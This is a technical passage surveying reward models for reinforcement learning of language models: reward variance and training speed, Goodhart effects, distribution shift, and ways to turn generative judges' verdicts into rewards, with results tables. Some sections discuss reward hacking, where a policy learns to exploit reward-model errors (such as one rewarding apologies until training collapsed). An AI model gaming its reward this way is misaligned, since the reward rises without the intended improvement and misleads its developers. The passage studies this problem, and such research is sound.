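| Scores for qualities 0, 0.9 and 1 | Pairs ranked correctly | After one round | After three rounds | One round, rescaled scores |
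|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (right order) | 3 of 3 | 0.885 | 0.993 | 0.916 |
| 0, 2, 1 (top two swapped) | 2 of 3 | 0.843 | 0.903 | 0.865 |
| 1, 0, 2 (bottom two swapped) | 2 of 3 | 0.746 | 0.952 | 0.781 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 (right order, flat) | 3 of 3 | 0.666 | 0.728 | 0.916 |

The two swaps give the same accuracy, but after one round, swapping the bottom two lowers quality over three times as much as swapping the top two, because it ranks a worthless response above a good one instead of confusing two good ones. After three rounds, swapping the top two is worse. The policy is now concentrating on the highest-scoring response, which has a quality of 0.9 if the top two are swapped and 1 if the bottom two are. Mistakes among the best responses therefore matter more under stronger optimisation. This fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that accuracy on pairs with a top-ranked response best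 predicted the results of PPO.

The flat scores have perfect accuracy, yet after one round they leave the policy worse than either swap does. They move the policy in the right direction but slowly, so ten rounds with them have the same effect as one round with scores of 0, 1 and 2. GRPO's rescaling removes the delay because it turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. It doesn't help when the order is wrong, and both swaps still end up below 0.916.

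### Reward variance and the speed of training

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues at Princeton (2025) studied flat scores in general. They measured flatness by reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for that prompt, over responses that the policy is likely to write. In the example above, the variance is 0.667 for scores of 0, 1 and 2, and 0.0067 for the flat scores.

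Low variance slows training because of how the policy learns. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, a step of training changes that parameter in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, every change is close to zero. The gradient could in principle grow quickly later on, but Razin and colleagues prove that low variance prevents this too. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by $\gamma$. Their theorem is

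$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

The bound applies to both the reward model's own score and true quality. The flat scores cut the variance by a factor of 100, which multiplies the minimum time by about 4.6.

The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, rewards between −1 and 1, and an exact gradient, which would require summing over every possible response. It gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The minimum is very loose because the constant $C$ contains $1/(8L^2J^2)$, where $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens and $J$ measures how strongly the policy's outputs react to its parameters. For responses of up to 512 tokens, $8L^2$ is about two million. $J$ can also grow during training, which would weaken the effect, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.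 The theorem therefore supports the claim that low variance slows training, but it can't predict how long training will take.

Two further theorems cover only tabular policies, in which every response has its own parameter. One shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and a very inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good response and ranks almost all the others in the wrong order, so with 100 possible responses its accuracy is at most 2%. These are extreme cases constructed to show that this can happen, and Razin and colleagues stress that the result doesn't mean that accurate models generally train policies poorly.

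The other theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but one policy almost never writes A and another almost never writes B. The first policy would learn almost nothing from a reward model that rewards only A. This could contribute to the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues observed, but they did not report reward variance.

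### What the variance experiments separate

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with the scalar model ArmoRM as the gold evaluator. They trained five scalar reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, and varied the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves every ranking but shrinks the differences between scores. They trained the policy, Pythia 2.8B, with a version of REINFORCE that compares two responses per prompt and does not divide by the standard deviation of their rewards.

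| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues first put all the models on the same scale, so a variance of 0.63 means that roughly 63% of the spread in a model's scores is between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, the share is only about a quarter. The rest of the spread is between prompts, which doesn't help the policy choose between responses.

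The flattened model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, some trained reward models even worked better than ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM defined true quality. Longer training removed this advantage, because quality under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could then fall. Accurate models also let the policy reach a given quality with less drift from its starting point.

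Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so comparing these models can't show which of the two matters. Only the flattened model separates variance from accuracy, and it is an artificial case that no developer would build. Its flaw would also disappear under GRPO's rescaling.

The next table gives correlations across the six reward models (excluding ArmoRM), measured after one epoch, which covers half of the training prompts. The last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of pairs.

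| Experiment | Variance and the reward model's own score | Variance and true quality | Variance plus accuracy, and true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, another gold evaluator | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Variance predicts how quickly the reward model's own score rises. It predicts gains in true quality much less reliably, and with only six points, a correlation of 0.4 is not clearly different from zero. Razin and colleagues attribute the weak result in the third row to the reward models' similar variances in that experiment.

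They also trained six policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true quality, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the heading.

| Starting policy | GRM Gemma 2 2B (88.4) | GRM Llama 3.2 3B (90.9) | Tulu V2 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
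| Pythia 2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, as the theory allows, but mainly among the smallest policies. For all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, the model with the highest RewardBench score produced the largest gain, though the differences in the last row are within the noise. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it always raised its own score the most, but it never produced the largest gain in true quality, so its high variance didn't compensate for its low accuracy.

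### Why rescaling is only a partial repair

Multiplying flat scores by a constant widens the gaps between them, but it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. When scores are nearly equal, noise can dominate that estimate, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise.

GRPO's rescaling has the same weakness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise, and shows that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable but amplifies noise when they are tightly clustered. For example, if scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 each carry random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top two will be ranked in the wrong order 24% of the time, and rescaling gives that mistake as much influence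 as a ranking based on clearly separated scores. In the paper's experiment with a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division improved the policy's win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard.

Group size also matters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, rescaling keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The rescaled rewards are always 1 and −1, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 5. Training then depends on how often the reward model ranks the policy's own pairs correctly, and variance no longer matters. The same paper reports that in larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation changed the balance a policy reached between two answers by up to 0.19.

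### Selecting for lucky errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its mildest form, called regressional Goodhart, responses with very high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have scoring errors in their favour, so their scores overstate the gain from selecting them.

Wen and colleagues derived what this implies for accuracy. They write the reward model's score as $r = r^* + z$, where $r^*$ is the gold score and $z$ is noise. They assume that both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$, and that the noise is independent of the gold score. Among responses that the reward model scores at $c$, the average gold score is then

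$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = d\,c, \qquad d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

So $d$ is the share of the apparent gain that is real. The same assumptions determine the accuracy on two responses drawn at random. Wen and colleagues solved that part numerically, but a standard result on normal distributions gives a simple formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

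| Accuracy | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

Under these assumptions, a developer needs to know only a reward model's accuracy, because two reward models with the same accuracy deliver the same share. The gold score never falls, since $d\,c$ keeps rising with $c$. Regressional Goodhart can therefore explain disappointing gains, but not the decline in gold score that defines overoptimization.

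In Wen and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, some reward models deviated far from the predicted curve. With one gold evaluator, the gold score hardly dropped as selection became stronger, which matches the derivation. With another, it fell for nearly all the reward models, including some of similar accuracy. The most likely reason is that the independence assumption fails. For example, a reward model that favours long answers makes errors that depend on the response's content, and a policy can learn to produce that content.

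The distribution of reward errors also affects whether a KL penalty can protect a policy from them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors are independent of quality and have light tails, meaning that extreme errors are exponentially rare, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. If the tails are heavy, some policies achieve an enormous reward with almost no drift from the original model and no gain in quality.

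Suppose a policy writes a worthless response once in a million samples, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The KL divergence of the new policy from the original is only about 0.08. If the reward model gives the response a score of 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10. If scores instead follow a standard normal distribution, a one-in-a-million response scores only about 4.8, and the same change raises the average by about 0.05.

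Kwa and colleagues examined two scalar reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both had scores consistent with light tails, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score very highly. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. These findings are reassuring about extreme scores, but they don't guarantee that a KL penalty works in practice, because Kwa and colleagues' positive result assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they expect that real errors are not.

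### Errors that the benchmark does not contain

A benchmark tests a reward model on fixed pairs of responses, but the policy's responses change during training. Training leads the policy to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, so a rare error can become common.

Suppose one in a thousand of the policy's first responses has a flaw that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and all the others score 0. Under the update rule from the three-response example, the flawed responses make up 13% of the policy's output after one round and 96% after two. If the flaw were just as rare in RewardBench, about six of its 5,970 responses would have it. Even if the reward model got all six pairs wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

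*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports on a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until the training run collapsed.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low test error but the resulting policy has high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best possible policy. Fluri and colleagues identify distribution shift as the main source of this mismatch. They prove that a low enough test error guarantees low regret in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch, and similar problems remain when training penalises drift. A developer therefore can't conclude from the guarantee that 90% accuracy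 is enough.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the intended improvement. But Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses. Both teams used responses from the policy before training, so neither measured accuracy on responses it wrote later.

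Distance from the training data may also be a poor guide to whether a reward model's scores are reliable. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies first trained with DPO, with weaker or stronger penalties for drift. Stronger penalties produced responses closer to the reward models' training data, but the models' scores for those responses differed more from one another. The paper suggests that the responses had become less varied and lay in a narrow region where the scores diverged.

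One remedy is to collect new judgements and update the reward model while the policy trains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses this remedy and the KL penalty, which it describes as inadequate on its own.

### Predictions for scalar and generative designs

The language-model experiments in this section used scalar reward models, so the predictions below for generative judges are inferences.

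Reward variance should be a particular problem for pointwise judges. In Liu, Zhong and colleagues' tests, judges gave many research reports the same grade. When every response in a group has the same grade, the variance is zero and no rescaling can create a difference. Scalar models rarely produce exact ties, but their small gaps may be noise. A judge that compares pairs avoids flat scores. If it compares four responses consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however little the responses differ. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses pairwise preferences in image generation because pointwise models give similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO then magnifies the gaps. But win rates also give full weight to comparisons that the judge can barely decide, so the differences between them may not be reliable.

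Under regressional Goodhart, reward models of equal accuracy should train equally good policies if their errors behave alike, but the errors of different designs may behave differently. A scalar model repeats the same error whenever it scores the same response, so a policy can learn to exploit it. When a thinking judge samples its reasoning, some of its errors are random, and these tend to cancel out over many training steps. At equal accuracy, the judge might therefore train the better policy. Similarly, a majority vote over 32 samples could raise benchmark accuracy more than it improves the policy, because it mostly removes errors that training would average out.

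Judges may also have an advantage because their outputs are bounded. A verdict or a grade from 1 to 10 has a maximum, which rules out the unlimited rewards in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case. A scalar score usually has no maximum, although Kwa and colleagues found no sign that the two scalar models they tested needed one.

The same-data experiments favour generative judges under distribution shift. Wang, Gan and colleagues' answer-only judges were less accurate than scalar models on familiar pairs but more accurate on other benchmarks, which suggests that their accuracy would hold up better as the policy's responses change. However, nobody had optimised the responses in those benchmarks against the judge. A policy trained against a judge could learn to write text that the judge rates highly for the wrong reasons, and accuracy on unfamiliar but ordinary responses doesn't measure how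 often that would happen.

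## Scalar and generative rewards compared in reinforcement learning

GRPO and PPO require a numerical reward for each response. A scalar reward model outputs one directly, but a generative judge usually performs best when comparing two responses, so developers have to convert its verdicts into numbers. In the 2026 experiments below, this conversion often changed the trained policy more than switching from a scalar model to a generative one did.

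### Ways to turn verdicts into numbers

Suppose the policy has written eight responses to a prompt, $o_1$ to $o_8$. One conversion uses the probability that the judge assigns to a label. The policy writes an extra reference response by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge then reads each sampled response in position A and the reference in position B, and the reward is the probability of the label A:

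$$r(x,o_i) = \pi_\phi(w = A \mid x, o_i, o_{ref})$$

This takes eight judge calls. It suits an answer-only judge better than a thinking judge, which has usually settled on a verdict before it writes the label, so the label's probability ends up close to 0 or 1. *RRC* found that only 12% of label probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9 for a pointwise judge that reasons first. When probabilities are this close to 0 or 1, GRPO gives a response that narrowly beat the reference about the same advantage as a clear winner.

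Win counting drops the reference and compares the sampled responses with one another. With $W_{ij}$ equal to 1 when the judge prefers $o_i$ to $o_j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ a constant, the reward for $o_i$ is

$$r_i = \alpha\,(W_{i1} + W_{i2} + \dots + W_{i8})$$

Wang, Zhu and colleagues showed the judge each of the 28 pairs in one order, chosen at random. To remove cycles ($a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, $c$ over $a$), they asked the judge about each pair several times, settled the pairs with the largest vote margins first, and ignored any later verdict that would create a cycle.

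A third conversion compares each response with a fixed set of $n$ anchors $a_1, \dots, a_n$, which a frozen reference policy writes before training starts. With $V_{ik}$ equal to 1 when the judge prefers $o_i$ to $a_k$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r_i = \alpha\,(V_{i1} + V_{i2} + \dots + V_{in})$$

The simplest conversion avoids comparison altogether and uses a pointwise judge's grade $s_i$ as the reward.

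Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, describe further variants. In one, the judge compares every response in the group with a single randomly chosen response, the pivot. In another, it reads several responses at once and writes a list of grades.

| Conversion | Reward for one response | Judge calls for eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | Probability that it beats the reference | 8 |
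| Win counting | Number of the other seven that it beats | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| Fixed anchors | Number of anchors that it beats | 64 with eight anchors |
| Pivot | Average score in comparisons with the pivot | 14 in both orders |
| Pointwise grade | Its own grade | 8 |
| Listwise grade | Its grade in a joint reading | 1 if the judge reads all eight together |

A majority vote over eight samples multiplies these figures by eight, so win counting would take 224 calls and eight anchors 512.

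Wang, Zhu and colleagues state that win counting for $m$ responses takes on the order of $m \log m$ calls, but their own count of pairs, $m(m-1)/2$, grows with the square of $m$. The two figures are close for eight responses (24 and 28), but for 64 responses $m \log m$ gives 384 calls and the actual number is 2,016. They present anchors as the option that needs fewer calls, which is true only with fewer than $(m-1)/2$ anchors. For eight responses, that means at most three anchors, and their main experiments used eight anchors.

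### Order preservation and margin awareness

Wang, Zhu and colleagues set two requirements for a reward. Order preservation means that the better of two responses gets the higher reward. Margin awareness means that the difference between two rewards is proportional to the difference in true quality. They show that under GRPO, a margin-aware reward gives the policy the same advantages as true quality would. Such a reward equals $bq + d$ for each prompt, where $q$ is true quality and $b$ is positive, and normalisation removes both constants.

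They argue that win counting meets both requirements, because a much better response beats more competitors. But win counts probably don't capture margins. If seven responses are nearly equal in quality and one is far worse, rewards based on true quality would give each of the seven an advantage of about 0.38 and the bad one −2.65. With win counting and a judge whose verdicts are consistent, the counts run from 7 down to 0, and the advantages are evenly spaced from 1.53 to −1.53. Training then makes three of the good responses less likely, and the weakest of them gets −1.09, close to the bad one's −1.53.

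Noisy verdicts reduce this effect. If the judge decides close pairs almost at random, similarly good responses win about equally often over many prompts, and the errors average out. But the method for removing cycles gives every group a strict ranking with evenly spaced rewards. In the ablation, it still raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Those gains are small, but they suggest getting the order right matters more here than preserving margins.

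Anchors can capture margins better. If the eight anchors in this example are spread evenly in quality between the bad response and the good ones, each good response beats all eight and the bad one beats none, which gives the same advantages as true quality would. But later in training, once every sampled response beats every anchor, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prefer fixed anchors to ones drawn from the current policy, because the reward for an unchanged response would fall as the policy improved. GRPO already cancels part of that drift by subtracting the group mean.

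### Scalar and generative rewards from HelpSteer3

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested these conversions by training scalar and generative reward models on HelpSteer3, with Llama backbones of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 examples, then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The next table gives results for policies that reason before they answer. The AlpacaEval and Arena Hard columns show win rates against answers from an older GPT-4, and the WildBench column shows a language-model judge's score out of 100. MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH have answers that can be checked automatically.

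| Reward | AlpacaEval, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena Hard, 8B | WildBench, 8B | MMLU-Redux, 8B | MATH, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 30.5 | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Label probability | 31.4 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Win counting | 36.4 | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Win counting, 8 votes | 37.8 | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
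| Eight anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Eight anchors, 8 votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

When label probabilities were used as the reward, the policy trained with the generative model scored higher on AlpacaEval than the one trained with the scalar model, by 0.9 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.6 at 8 billion. Neither lead is clear, because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and each win rate is uncertain by about 1.7 points. On the last three benchmarks, the policy trained on the 8-billion-parameter generative model's label probabilities did worse than the one trained with the scalar model. Removing the generative model's reasoning changed the AlpacaEval result by no more than a point.

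Counting wins with the same generative models raised AlpacaEval scores by another 5.0 and 2.9 points. The 3-billion-parameter judge with win counting also beat the 8-billion-parameter scalar model, 36.4 to 33.2. The pattern held for policies that answer without reasoning, and for Qwen2.5 7B as the policy. With Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval scores were 27.8 with the scalar model, 30.9 with label probabilities, 33.2 with win counting and 34.5 with anchors.

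All the rewards did poorly on knowledge. Training on the scalar model's scores lowered the MMLU-Redux score from 55.4 to 52.7. Win counting and anchors kept it about where it started, and only the versions with eight votes improved it.

### How far the experiment isolates the design

The generative models also learned from examples of reasoning in HelpSteer3's written human feedback, which a Bradley-Terry loss can't use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the comparison controlled because the preference labels are the same, but the gap between the two designs includes the effect of that feedback.

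This objection doesn't affect the comparison between conversions, because the same generative model produced the label probabilities and the win counts. But the conversions differ in computation: win counting takes 28 calls and label probability takes eight. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore reran the label-probability method with as many calls as the ranking methods used and combined the repeated judgements by majority vote. Their results for the 3-billion-parameter models allow a rough breakdown of the gain.

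| Reward, 3B models | AlpacaEval | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 30.5 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| Label probability | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Label probability with extra calls | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| Win counting | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |

On AlpacaEval, 0.9 points of the 5.9-point gain come from changing the model, 1.4 from more computation and 3.6 from counting wins. On MATH, most of the gain comes from changing the model, and counting wins adds only 0.4 points to the run with extra calls. Averaging the probabilities did worse than taking a majority vote, scoring 30.1 on AlpacaEval.

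Language models judge the first three benchmarks in the larger table, with GPT-5 as the final evaluator for AlpacaEval. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also chose each policy's final checkpoint by its GPT-4o score on 500 validation prompts. A generative reward model may favor the same kinds of answers as these judges, so part of the gain could come from policies learning to write what language models score highly. Length doesn't explain the whole gain, since the AlpacaEval figures correct for it. The MATH results, which don't depend on a judge, are more reassuring for the 8-billion-parameter models, where win counting beats the scalar model by 4.4 points, than for the 3-billion-parameter ones. MATH here has only 500 problems, so each score is uncertain by about two points.

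The scalar baseline could have been stronger. Wang, Zhu and colleagues left scalar models out of the test with extra calls because repeating a scalar judgement gives the same score, but a developer could spend the extra computation on a larger scalar model or on averaging several. A developer could also rank the eight scalar scores and use the ranks as rewards, which needs no extra model calls. If win counting helps mainly because it stops one extreme score from dominating a group, ranking would help a scalar model too. Without this control, we can't tell whether the gain comes from comparing responses or just from using ranks.

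Results were stable for values of the constant $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and got worse above 1. GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant that multiplies all the rewards, so $\alpha$ should make no difference by itself. It probably matters because policies that reason also earn 1 point for following the required format. At the chosen value of 0.1, winning all seven comparisons earns 0.7, less than the format bonus, while a large $\alpha$ makes the reward for wins far outweigh the bonus. Policies that don't reason earn no format bonus, and win counting beat the scalar model by similar margins for them (5.5 points at 3 billion parameters and 4.5 at 8 billion), so the bonus doesn't explain the main result.

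### Grading mathematics with a judge trained on the policy's own responses

Mathematics is a different test because a judge that can work out the answer can grade responses against it. Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their method reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model (RLLM). The judge grades responses one at a time for mathematics and in pairs for chat.

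The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 responses to each of a set of hard problems, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labels each response correct or incorrect. Balancing the two classes leaves 18,774 examples. The judge, Qwen3-32B, then learns with GRPO to reason about a response and predict its label, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Aggarwal and colleagues call this on-policy training because the judge learns from responses by the policy it will later grade. The policy then trains on 3,000 problems whose answers simple rules can't check, and the judge grades its responses without seeing the reference answers. The scores below are averages over five sets of competition problems.

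| Reward model | Design | Average score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 35.2 |
| Athene-RM 8B | Scalar | 29.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 36.0 |
| AceMath 7B | Scalar, for mathematics | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Prompted judge | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompted judge | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted judge | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted judge | 41.9 |
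| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's responses | Trained judge | 43.4 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that language models make better reward models than scalar ones, but the most closely matched pair in the table supports a more cautious conclusion. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 and the Llama judge have the same backbone, and their policies scored 36.0 and 35.7. The judge had no special training, which puts it at a disadvantage, but the generative format alone brought no gain. The judges that did better than the scalar models are all newer models that reason well. Size can't be the whole reason, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge beat all three scalar models, each more than four times as large. The table doesn't include a scalar model built on Qwen3-32B, which would show how much of the lead comes from the backbone.

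The scores are noisy, so differences of one or two points between neighbouring rows may mean little. On one competition, policies trained with two different reward models both scored exactly 33.30, and policies trained with two others both scored exactly 26.70. These scores match 10 and 8 correct answers out of 30, which is odd for averages over 16 attempts.

The same caution applies to the case for on-policy training, although the direction of the effect is plausible. The policy trained with the on-policy judge scored 43.4. Judges trained the same way on responses from a Llama model or Qwen3-8B led to scores of 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the score with the untrained Qwen3-32B as judge. Both of these judges had become more accurate on held-out responses of the kind they trained on, but the gain didn't carry over to the policy's responses. Scalar models have the same problem with distribution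 shift.

A more accurate judge didn't always produce a better policy. Giving the untrained Qwen3-32B judge the reference answer made its verdicts 16% more accurate, yet the policy scored 41.2 with the reference and 41.9 without it. After both judges were trained, the scores were 43.2 and 43.4. A judge also has to be more capable than the policy to benefit from training. Training Qwen3-1.7B to grade its own responses hardly changed its accuracy, and the policy's score fell from 38.8 to 37.8.

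For chat, Aggarwal and colleagues used the untrained Qwen3-1.7B to judge pairs of its own responses. The judge scored both responses in each pair from 0 to 10, and each response's reward was its average score over all its pairs. After training on 1,000 user prompts, the policy scored 43.9 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.0 when trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 and 38.0 with Athene-RM, both scalar models. On Arena Hard's difficult prompts, the policy trained with the judge beat the better of the two scalar-trained policies by 2.5 points, but training with Athene-RM gave the best creative writing score, 15.8 to 14.7. When the policy answered without reasoning first, training with the judge beat training with Athene-RM, the better scalar model in this setting, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval. The judge has less than a quarter of the scalar models' parameters, but it had to compare every pair of responses.

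### Pointwise grades learned from preferences

A pointwise judge needs only one call per response, but training one normally requires graded responses, and most human data consist of preferences. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, get around this by training a judge's grades on pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques with grades from 0 to 10 for the chosen response, and four for the rejected one, without seeing the two together. Each grade then earns a reward of 1 or −1:

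$$r^c_i = 2\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[s^c_i > \bar s^{\,r} + \delta\big] - 1, \qquad r^r_j = 2\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[s^r_j < \bar s^{\,c} - \delta\big] - 1$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\bar s^{\,r}$ and $\bar s^{\,c}$ are the average grades of the rejected and chosen responses. The margin $\delta$ is 0 if annotators called the chosen response "better" and 1 if they called it "much better". Suppose the chosen response gets grades of 8, 8, 7 and 6, the rejected one gets 5, 6, 6 and 7, and $\delta$ is 1. Grades for the chosen response must exceed 7, so only the two 8s earn 1. Grades for the rejected response must be below 6.25, so the 5 and the two 6s earn 1 and the 7 earns −1. GRPO normalises the two groups of grades separately and updates the judge.

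Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the size of the gap between chosen and rejected grades, by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over all combinations of the two. Training collapsed because widening the gap always increased the reward slightly, so the judge pushed its grades towards the extremes.

Their benchmark comparison includes a scalar model with the same backbone as the judges, which the experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues lacked. All the models below use Qwen3-32B, and the trained ones learned from the same 21,000 HelpSteer3 pairs.

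| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, squared-error loss | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pointwise judge, untrained | 76.8 | 68.9 | 72.9 |
| Pointwise judge, IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

The generative judges lead the Bradley-Terry model by 5.5 and 6.1 points on average. The untrained judge already matches or beats that model, which means much of the generative advantage here comes from keeping the backbone's ability to reason. Ties are also less common than the earlier evidence on research reports might suggest. IRPM's judge gave equal grades to 8.2% of benchmark pairs, and averaging eight grades per response reduced this to 0.47%.

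Song and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B on WebInstruct, a dataset of questions from the web, and tested the policy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that can be scored without a judge. With one grade per response, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with the scalar Skywork-Reward model built on Gemma 2 27B or the pairwise judge RRM. Beating RM-R1, another pairwise judge, required four grades per response, which raised accuracy to 56.6%. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 65.0%, close to the 66.6% of a policy trained on the reference answers with four times as much data.

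The comparison between scalar and generative rewards is weaker than it looks, because the scalar Skywork model dates from 2024 and has a different backbone and training data from the generative judge. Song and colleagues measured running time with a scalar model built on the same backbone as their judge, but they used Skywork to compare accuracy.

### The generative advantage after counting the cost

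Two of the three studies report how long training took.

| Study | Reward | Training the reward model | Training the policy | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 8B | Scalar | | 8.2 hours | 33.2 |
| | Label probability | | 10.5 hours | 35.8 |
| | Win counting | | 13.2 hours | 38.7 |
| | Eight anchors | | 10.6 hours | 39.4 |
| | Eight anchors, 8 votes | | 11.8 hours | 41.3 |
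| Song and colleagues, 32B | Scalar | 21 hours | 38 hours | |
| | Pairwise judge (RM-R1) | 60 hours | 108 hours | |
| | Pointwise judge (IRPM) | 82 hours | 47 hours | |

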